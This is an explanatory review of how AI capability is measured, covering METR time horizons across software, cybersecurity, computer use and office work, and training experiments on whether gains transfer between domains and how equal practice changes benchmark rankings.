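The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

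The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's results for tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Nine benchmarks in 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. For each benchmark, METR estimated how long the tasks take people and combined those times with published AI scores, running almost no new tests. The quality of the time estimates varied a lot. For a set of competition mathematics problems, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions.

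Many leaderboards publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. METR therefore assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the published score. This works well when the score is near 50%, but further from 50% the estimate depends more on the assumed slope. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people 20 minutes and a model scores 90%. Its estimated horizon is about four hours with a slope of 0.6, but 71 minutes with a slope of 1.2.

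| Domain | 50% horizon of the best systems | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contest mathematics, science questions, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | not comparable | about 20 months |

The mathematics, science and software results were close enough that METR's original software trend no longer looked like an outlier. Computer use was at a far lower level but improving at a similar rate. Its 50-fold gap amounts to between five and six doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling.

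The speed of progress varied much more. The horizon for contest mathematics doubled in about 3 months, compared with 20 months for Tesla's driving software. At those rates, two years would multiply the mathematics horizon by 256 and the driving horizon by 2.3.

The 20-month figure for driving needs more caution than the others, and it describes only Tesla's software. METR took the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the human takes over, from a website that collects drivers' reports. It converted that distance to time using assumed speeds and treated an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. Drivers may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

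### Where human time is a poor unit

The horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR therefore excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

Video understanding did not meet this requirement. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to 50% would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of what it can do. Long irrelevant stretches of video could have hidden a real relationship between length and success, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with labels for the relevant segments. The length of those segments barely affected its success either. METR suspects that a question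 about a long film often takes no more steps than a question about a short clip.

Price also failed as a substitute for human time on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where the fee for a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, human time predicted the success of weaker models. But as the benchmark saturated, the best models did about as well on questions that take people longer as on quick ones, so their time horizon can't be reliably estimated.

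Even within software, equal multiples of the time horizon don't always mean equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

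Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line did. The overall trend still holds, because they also estimated each system's ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's published points. METR's chart therefore appears to track ability at software tasks well, even where the labels in minutes are misleading.

### Software reaches the end of the scale

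METR released a larger test, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 times come from people doing the task, and the rest are estimates.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
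| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the others are METR's figures from January. METR corrected a statistical error in March, so its later figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

On METR's updated set of 228 tasks, more than half of them new or revised, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On the old set, it had doubled every 165 and 109 days, respectively. Much of the difference came from the change in tasks, since METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for a version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. If such an update can shift the doubling time by a month within one domain, a one-month difference between two domains is very weak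 evidence that one is progressing faster.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR was running out of tasks that the system failed. Testers need such tasks to find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The best systems have therefore kept pace with the earlier trend, at least on tasks with clear answers.

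### Cybersecurity keeps pace with software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% horizon as its headline measure, with each model limited to 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text) per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

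AISI's estimate of the doubling time in cybersecurity fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The February estimate is for models since late 2024, and leaving out any single model changed it to no less than 4.1 and no more than 5.0 months. AISI got 4.2 months when it applied the same 80% standard to METR's software results, so AI seems to be improving at about the same speed in both domains. The domains also overlap, because much of cybersecurity consists of reading and writing code.

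Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but the test could not show by how much because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Simulated attacks on small company networks provide some evidence for the jump. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither network had active defenders.

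Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found somewhat slower progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the time horizon Lyptus measured doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. The study's best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, reached about three hours at 50% success. That is below the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 on software, although the tasks and token limits differ.

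### Computer use on longer tasks

An AI system can do well on short computer tasks and still fail most longer ones. The original OSWorld benchmark tests work in ordinary desktop programs, and its median task takes people about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the corrected version. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces these short tasks with 108 longer ones, which take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, while new emails arrive that change what it should claim. Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the longer tasks, though it earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

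If we treat every task as having the median length and assume a slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives a horizon of about 13 minutes for a score of 83.5% on two-minute tasks, and about 20 minutes for a score of 20.6% on 1.6-hour tasks. The fall from 83.5% to 20.6% is therefore roughly what we would expect from longer tasks alone.

These estimates are crude. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, which is less than a 20-minute horizon and the assumed slope would imply. They completed none of the tasks longer than 163 minutes. Still, a horizon of 13 to 20 minutes would be about 35 to 55 times shorter than METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on software, similar to the gap in 2025. AI systems would then have improved at computer use about as fast as at software, without catching up.

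Agents now fail for different reasons. More than 75% of the failed attempts examined in the first OSWorld study involved inaccurate mouse clicks. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures on its new tasks to agents forgetting instructions, missing new information, guessing when they should ask the user, or not checking their work. Visual skill no longer stands out as the main weakness. On tasks that demand visual precision, GPT-5.5 earned 51% of the partial credit, slightly more than its overall 49.5%, while Opus 4.7 earned 44%, compared with about 49% overall. Both did worse on tasks where they had to work out or keep track of information that the instructions didn't contain.

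### Text-based work outside software

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a far wider range of work. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations, turned them into written assignments, and gave these to 41 language models. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people 1.5 hours, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded on more than 70%.

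The horizon in this study doubled every 2.7 months, slightly faster than in METR's software tests. But the doubling times are a misleading way to compare progress in office work and software, because success in this study hardly depended on task length. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, well below the 0.25 at which METR stops treating the horizon as meaningful. When the slope is this shallow, a small improvement at every length moves the 50% point a long way.

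Changes in log-odds at a fixed task length give a fairer comparison. The rise from 60% to 70% in 15 months is a gain of about 0.35 a year. On METR's tasks, a doubling every 89 days with a slope of 0.6 is a gain of about 2.5 a year. A 50% success rate would rise to 59% after a year at the first pace and to 92% at the second. Mertens and colleagues estimate a gentler slope from METR's data, which would lower the 92% to 79%. On either estimate, models improved several times faster on METR's software tasks than on this broader range of work. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this reason.

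Computer and mathematical occupations in the study had almost the same slope as the average, so a lack of technical work doesn't explain the flat slope. The researchers think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks often have one right outcome, such as finding a subtle bug, while theirs are open-ended, with many answers a manager might accept. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most occupations. However, the study covered only written tasks on which GPT-4 had estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time, and the prompts contained all the information the models needed.

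### Does progress follow checkable answers?

The main explanation for fast progress in mathematics and code is that a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A program can test code in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a research plan is good, and experts may still disagree. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a "verifier's rule", proposed by Wei in 2025, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Karpathy explains the differences between domains in the same way.

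Contest mathematics, competitive programming and cybersecurity all fit the pattern of faster progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR's new judgement tasks, which are harder to verify, seem to fit as well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that ability is low, but to measure how fast it is improving, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models.

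Self-driving fits the rule less well. A disengagement is a fairly clear sign of failure, yet Tesla's horizon doubled only every 20 months. The rule could reasonably be amended to require that checks also be cheap and safe to repeat, since a car can't learn by crashing thousands of times on real roads. But that would mean a clear success signal alone isn't enough for fast progress.

Computer use is a better test because a program can often check whether the right file exists or the right form has been submitted. But its horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software. This is still consistent with the rule, which is about the speed of improvement, because computer use was improving about as fast as software. A later start or poor tools for controlling the screen could explain the shorter horizons.

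Models can also improve without checkable answers. No program can grade most of the work in the study by Mertens and colleagues, but success rates still rose across most occupations, though more slowly than in software. The software horizon was also growing exponentially from 2019, years before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so training on checkable problems can't explain the earlier trend, though it may explain why growth sped up in 2024.

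Domains where work is easy to check also tend to have other advantages. In software, the web holds a vast amount of code, customers pay well for programming tools, and AI developers use those tools themselves. Any of these could speed up progress, and comparing software with other domains can't separate their effects.

### Why benchmarks favour fast domains

Automatic scoring affects the evidence about AI progress as well as how systems are trained. It is cheap and gives the same result no matter who runs it, so benchmark makers prefer tasks that allow it, and developers can easily train on similar tasks. METR expects all benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same domain. It also thinks people may build benchmarks where they expect progress soon.

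The effect on the overall picture can be large. Suppose the doubling time is 4 months in half of all domains and 20 months in the other half, and that researchers build benchmarks for 80% of the fast domains but only 20% of the slow ones. Four out of five benchmarks would then show the 4-month pace, although it holds for only half of the domains. METR's study provided little information about management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, because its benchmarks hardly test the skills these jobs require.

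The bias exists within domains too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's software tasks are unrealistic, citing limits METR itself had listed. A program scores every task, none involves working with other agents, and few punish a single mistake. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this selects for clear-cut tasks. He says that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could handle inside the company at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months of one company's data can't establish a trend, and staff may hand over harder work as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress.

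Some benchmarks introduce the opposite bias. Certain visual puzzles are designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Such tests make current systems look weak compared with people, and may later make progress look sudden because scores start near zero.

The time horizon also can't be measured in domains where nobody knows how long the tasks take people. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, notes that only a few benchmarks report human completion times, and that more would have to before horizons could be compared widely. In 2025, OSWorld was almost the only domain with a short horizon in METR's data, so METR couldn't tell whether domains that start far behind usually catch up or stagnate.

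## Training experiments on whether gains transfer

Comparing finished models can't show why some domains improve faster than others, because the models differ in too many ways. Epoch AI points out that developers are investing heavily in specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. That fits the contingent explanation that each ability takes separate work, but developers might buy the same data even if training on it also improved everything else.

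Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by training a copy of a model on one kind of task, then testing both the copy and the original on other kinds. The two differ only in the extra training, so it must have caused any difference in their results larger than noise. A copy trained only on mathematics should also get better at law if the deep explanation is right, but not if the contingent one is.

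Transfer is the gain on untrained tasks relative to the gain on trained ones. Suppose mathematics training raises a model's mathematics score from 40% to 60% and its law score from 50% to 55%. Transfer to law is then 5/20, or 25%. Transfer is zero if the law score stays the same and negative if the score falls. Researchers call such a fall forgetting. The ratio is unreliable when the trained gain is tiny, because dividing by a small number can make any side effect look large.

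### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Two copies used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions. A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the team kept only those with the right final answer. One copy learned from long chains of reasoning, and the other from solutions the larger model wrote with its "thinking" mode off. A third copy used reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

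The team then tested each copy on four benchmarks of mathematics, four of other reasoning (science, code, planning and medicine) and four that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation. The averages below come from the individual benchmark scores. (The paper gives 60.0 for one of them, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
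| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Supervised, "thinking" off | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The copy trained with reinforcement learning transferred about 80% of its mathematics gain to other reasoning tasks and 29% to tasks that need little reasoning. The copy trained to imitate long reasoning transferred 69% to other reasoning tasks, but it lost more on tasks that need little reasoning than it had gained in mathematics.

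Huan and colleagues define their transfer index using percentage gains instead of points. The index gives the copy trained with "thinking" off a transfer of 741.5% to other reasoning, because it divides by the gain in mathematics, which was close to zero for that copy. The paper's values for the other two copies, 79.6% and 68.6%, match a calculation in points. The defined formula would give about 84% for reinforcement learning and 86% for imitating long reasoning, so reinforcement learning has no advantage in other reasoning on that measure.

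Most of the transfer to other reasoning came from one benchmark, a planning test called ACPBench. The untrained model scored 10.7% on it, and all three trained copies scored between 65% and 69%. Because the copies were trained so differently, their similar gains suggest that they had mainly learned to give an answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the average gain in other reasoning is 9.5 points for reinforcement learning and 0.9 points for imitating long reasoning. Transfer for reinforcement learning falls from 80% to 36%, but its advantage over imitation is clearer, because transfer for imitation is only 4%.

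Supervised fine-tuning caused large losses. On IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, the score fell from 69% to about 42% in both supervised copies, but was 70% after reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues think that copying another model's text disturbs a model's existing knowledge, whereas reinforcement learning builds on text the model could already produce. Their finding that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less supports this explanation.

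The measurements of the model's internal activity fit less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitating long reasoning (38.2), although the scores differed by 32 points. The experiment also changed both the training method and who wrote the solutions. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on its own correct solutions would have shown which of these causes the forgetting.

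The team also tested more than 20 published reasoning models. Gains transferred more in the models trained with reinforcement learning, and this held across model sizes and families. The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison is only supporting evidence.

### Which domains help each other

Mathematics might be an unusually good or bad domain to train on. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tried six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will output without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time, and on all 18,000 together.

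Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but they improved much less at logic, simulation and table tasks unless they trained on the domain being tested. The pattern was nearly the same at both model sizes. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores on the easier benchmarks far more than on competition mathematics and harder programming problems.

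Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the models were trained on before the experiment. Qwen2.5's training data contains plenty of text about mathematics, code and science. Reinforcement learning on almost anything might therefore bring out abilities the model already has in these subjects, whereas the model would have to learn logic puzzles more or less from scratch. If so, some of the apparent transfer to mathematics comes from abilities learned earlier, and the domain used for reinforcement learning hardly matters.

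To test whether training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, one experiment measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full collection beat the untrained one when each had a few attempts, but the untrained model caught up when each had 64. Training had made correct solutions more frequent without making many new problems solvable. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the trained model kept its lead, so it seems to have learned something new. The larger trained model also kept its lead in mathematics, so the result depends on model size.

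The Zebra puzzles are also the clearest case of a task that needs its own training data. Three other 7-billion-parameter models, built on the same Qwen2.5 base but trained on mathematics or on science and technical subjects, scored 1% or less. The model trained on all six domains scored 39%. Wrongly formatted answers may partly explain the near-zero scores, but a general reasoning ability strong enough to raise scores on every task should have produced more than 1%.

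The model trained on all the domains together usually matched or beat the models trained on a single domain, though it also had six times as much training data (18,000 examples). A developer can therefore improve many abilities in one model without much interference, as the contingent explanation requires.

Training on six domains was not enough to give models a clear advantage on the two benchmarks outside those domains, IFEval and a mixed test called LiveBench. The results therefore don't clearly show that broad training builds a general ability that narrow training doesn't. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on all six domains scored 36% on IFEval and 19% on LiveBench, while a rival trained mainly on science and technical subjects scored 40% and 20%. At 32 billion parameters, the broadly trained model led two mathematics-trained rivals by 5 to 6 points on LiveBench but tied with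 the better of them on IFEval.

### Further training of models that already reason

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less transfer. They compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks of mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other domains.

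Results varied widely among the 18 models behind these averages. Eight got worse even in their own domains, so they had no gain to transfer. The other ten gained 9.9 points on average in their own domains and lost 1.7 elsewhere, though four of them improved elsewhere too. Results differed even between two sizes of the same programming model. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on other subjects, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 on both.

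Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. Before its training on finance, one model scored 3% on PubMedQA, which asks medical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score far higher, so the scoring software probably failed to parse most of the answers. Changes in such a score may reflect how the model formats its answers more than what it knows about medicine.

Hu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a larger model how to reason, and used reinforcement learning to train three copies of it. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from a single domain, either mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive questions. Training on mathematics also improved performance on code, but the copies trained on mathematics and code both got worse at law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions got better at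 mathematics but worse in its own domain.

Hu and colleagues interpret the last result as a sign that loosely structured reasoning contains the skills needed for structured reasoning. That conclusion is odd, because the training failed at its own task. Cheng and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that math performance improves after almost any reinforcement learning because these models have already learned a lot of mathematics.

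Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with another starting model and with another training algorithm.

| Starting model and algorithm | Gain in mathematics | Change elsewhere | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | +3.1 | −1.8 | −58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DAPO | +4.0 | −1.3 | −32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | +6.5 | +1.4 | 22% |

They stress that the gap between the two gains was about 5 points every time. But outside mathematics, the Llama model improved by a statistically significant amount, while the other model got worse. It matters whether a model carries over some of its gain or gets worse elsewhere, and here that depended on the starting model.

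The models' starting points may also explain why Huan and colleagues found much more transfer than Hu and colleagues. Huan and colleagues began with a base model that had little practice in answering questions, so training on mathematics may have taught it to work through problems and state an answer, which helps with almost any task. Hu and colleagues' model could already do that, so it had fewer general skills left to learn. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the models also differed in size by a factor of nine. If it is right, the large early transfer from reasoning training is a poor guide to the effects of further training on today's models. Hu and colleagues also found that the gap between trained and untrained domains widened during training, then levelled off.

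### Hard problems and easy problems

Transfer can fail even within what people would call one ability. Cheng and colleagues compared mathematics training on problems of all levels with the same training on mainly hard problems. The hard set raised the score on AIME 2024, a competition test, from 15.8% to 21.7%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the model trained on the hard set scored 73.1%, against 82.3% for the model trained on all levels. The two scored about equally on a harder programming benchmark.

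*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Bhatia trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, from scratch to solve the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. After training on only a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards, the model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It had not memorised them, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

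Bhatia then gave the model a board one move away from the solution. The model made several moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It assigned its initial wrong moves a probability above 97%. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data contained almost no easy boards.

People who can solve a hard 15 puzzle board can also solve an easy one, so they tend to treat solving the puzzle as one ability with easier and harder cases, but for this model the near-solved boards were a different task. Results from a network that small, trained on one puzzle by imitation, are weak evidence about how a large model would behave. But Bhatia knew everything the model had been trained on, and researchers working with Qwen or Llama don't know that about their models.

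### Giving every model the same practice

The experiments so far add training to one model and look for gains on other tasks. Researchers can also start with models whose scores already differ, give them all the same training on the tested task, and measure how much of the difference remains.

Suppose an older model scores 50% on a benchmark and a newer one scores 70%. Both then train on the same practice questions, none of which are on the test. The older model rises to 76% and the newer one to 80%, so the lead shrinks from 20 points to 4. The newer model owed 16 points of its original lead to having had more preparation for this kind of task before the comparison began. Only the remaining 4 points are a reason to expect it to do better on tasks that neither model has practised.

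Scores bunch together as they approach 100%, which could shrink the lead on its own. Log-odds correct for some of this, and in log-odds the lead still falls by nearly three quarters, from 0.85 to 0.23.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 open models ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare models fairly, they estimated how much better a newer model does than an older one trained with the same amount of computing power:

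A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r.

A is the model's accuracy and C is the computing power used in its main training. Below the threshold c, a model only guesses and scores r. Above it, accuracy rises with the logarithm of C at rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal computing power.

| Newer models' lead at equal computing power | Before practice | After equal practice |
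| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

The models practiced on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this practice, the newer models' remaining lead over the older ones was not statistically distinguishable from zero on either benchmark. The older models gained far more from the practice, as would be expected if the newer ones had already done something similar. Scores still rose steadily with computing power, so they had not hit a ceiling.

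Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the newer models' lead using only older models. They trained one copy of each model on the practice questions. These copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than copies without that training, close to the real gap between generations. After both groups received the same further practice, the difference was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

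"Training on the test task" differs from contamination because the models don't have to see the test questions. Developers may include question-and-answer data in a model's early training, or choose the mix of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. To find out which kind of preparation mattered, the team changed the format of the questions. On two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense), a model is normally given the question without the options, and its answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation. Newer models had almost no lead in this format. When the team listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the lead rose to 12.0 and 11.4 points.

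Conversely, the newer models' lead on MMLU fell to 0.8 points when the questions had no listed options. Relative to their computing power, they had become better at answering multiple-choice questions but hardly more knowledgeable. Memorising the test would probably have given them at least some advantage in both formats.

Later work suggests how a model can be able to use a fact in one format but not in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a language model becomes able to use individual facts during training. Once the model could use a fact in some formats, the researchers checked whether it could also use it in an additional format by the expected point in training. It could in 72% of cases when the additional format was multiple-choice questions, but in only 32% when it was sentence completion. A test in one format is therefore an incomplete measure of what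 a model knows.

Equal practice also makes what looks like a sudden leap in ability appear in smaller models. On MMLU, models trained before November 2023 did no better than guessing until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. After practice on 64,000 examples, they beat guessing with about a twentieth as many operations. The smaller models already had much of the necessary ability but lacked practice in showing it.

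These results weaken the evidence that newer models learn more in general from the same computing power, but they are consistent with other kinds of progress. Practice makes a model better at the practised task, and someone who wants school mathematics solved doesn't care where the skill came from. The comparison also holds computing power equal, although developers have greatly increased it, and ignores the cost of running a model. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took similar computing power to train, but has about a ninth of the parameters and is therefore much cheaper to use.

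### Rankings after equal practice

If models rank differently across benchmarks because they were unevenly prepared, giving them equal practice should make the rankings agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's own practice questions, 1,464 copies in all.

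Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12% on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even benchmarks in the same subject had agreed poorly before. For example, τ for the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

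The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. Uneven preparation therefore seems to explain a good part of what looks like separate abilities in ordinary benchmark scores. This is the best experimental evidence for a single dimension, but it concerns what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, or how well it does after practice. That is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning than to leaderboard scores.

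The single dimension also appears before any practice. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this test agreed with the rankings after practice, with an average τ of 0.78. The ability to predict text seems to share a common source with the ability to learn many different tasks.

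This dimension could mostly reflect the amount of training. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and those trained with more computing power scored higher on the first component. As with other general factors, size alone could explain that pattern. But most of the computing power went into predicting general text, not into training each ability separately. It is hard to explain how this prepared models to learn grammar judgements, medical questions and arithmetic alike unless these abilities share something.

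Together with the transfer experiments, these results suggest that general training on text raises a model's potential on many tasks at once, much as the deep explanation predicts. They also suggest that later training on particular tasks turns that potential into scores, but mostly benefits similar tasks. Because a released model's results reflect both stages, a developer that spends more on later training in coding can pull ahead there without gaining much in law.

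Zhang and colleagues could use only benchmarks with at least 1,000 practice examples, and dropped six where practice didn't work properly, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. This selection favours the method somewhat. Nearly all the remaining benchmarks are multiple-choice or similar, and none tests long tasks with tools, where abilities may be less closely related.

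### Small models with unknown histories

All these experiments used open models, ranging from fewer than 100 million parameters to 70 billion. The largest model in the transfer experiments had 32 billion. Few outsiders can run such experiments on the leading commercial systems, since some companies don't easily allow customers to fine-tune their models. Gains might transfer better or worse in larger models. In Cheng and colleagues' work, the larger model seemed to learn more that was new, but Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the trained domain than outside it.

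The training runs were also short and narrow. Cheng and colleagues used 3,000 examples per domain, and Hu and colleagues went through their 40,000 problems once. Developers train on far more kinds of task, and transfer might appear only with that variety. A better test would be to train a large model on all but one of several dozen domains and see whether it improves as fast on the omitted domain as on the others.

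The greatest difficulty is that experimenters call a task "untrained" if they didn't train the model on it themselves, even though the model may have been trained on it earlier. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note in *Position* (2025) that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests. Researchers can at least check the training data they add. For *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a team compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for both copied and reworded problems. Such a check doesn't cover the data used to train the starting model.

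A model's earlier training can make a gain look like transfer. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or known to be wrong, an effect that was much weaker in other model families. The content of the training can't explain such a gain. A transfer experiment on these models therefore needs a control group trained for just as long with random rewards. If mathematics training raises a science score by 10 points and training with random rewards raises it by 7, only 3 points are evidence that learning mathematics helps with science.

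## Checking gains with unseen tests

Running a control group with random rewards requires training the model, which outsiders can rarely do with the leading systems. But they can write questions that no model has seen and compare models' scores on them with published scores. A score can rise without a matching rise in ability in four main ways, and each needs a different check.

| What raises the score | How to check |
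| --- | --- |
| The training data contained the questions or answers (contamination) | Write new questions of the same kind and difficulty |
| The developer tuned the model to the test's format | Ask for the same knowledge in another format |
| The developer tried many versions and submitted the luckiest | Test the chosen version again on fresh data |
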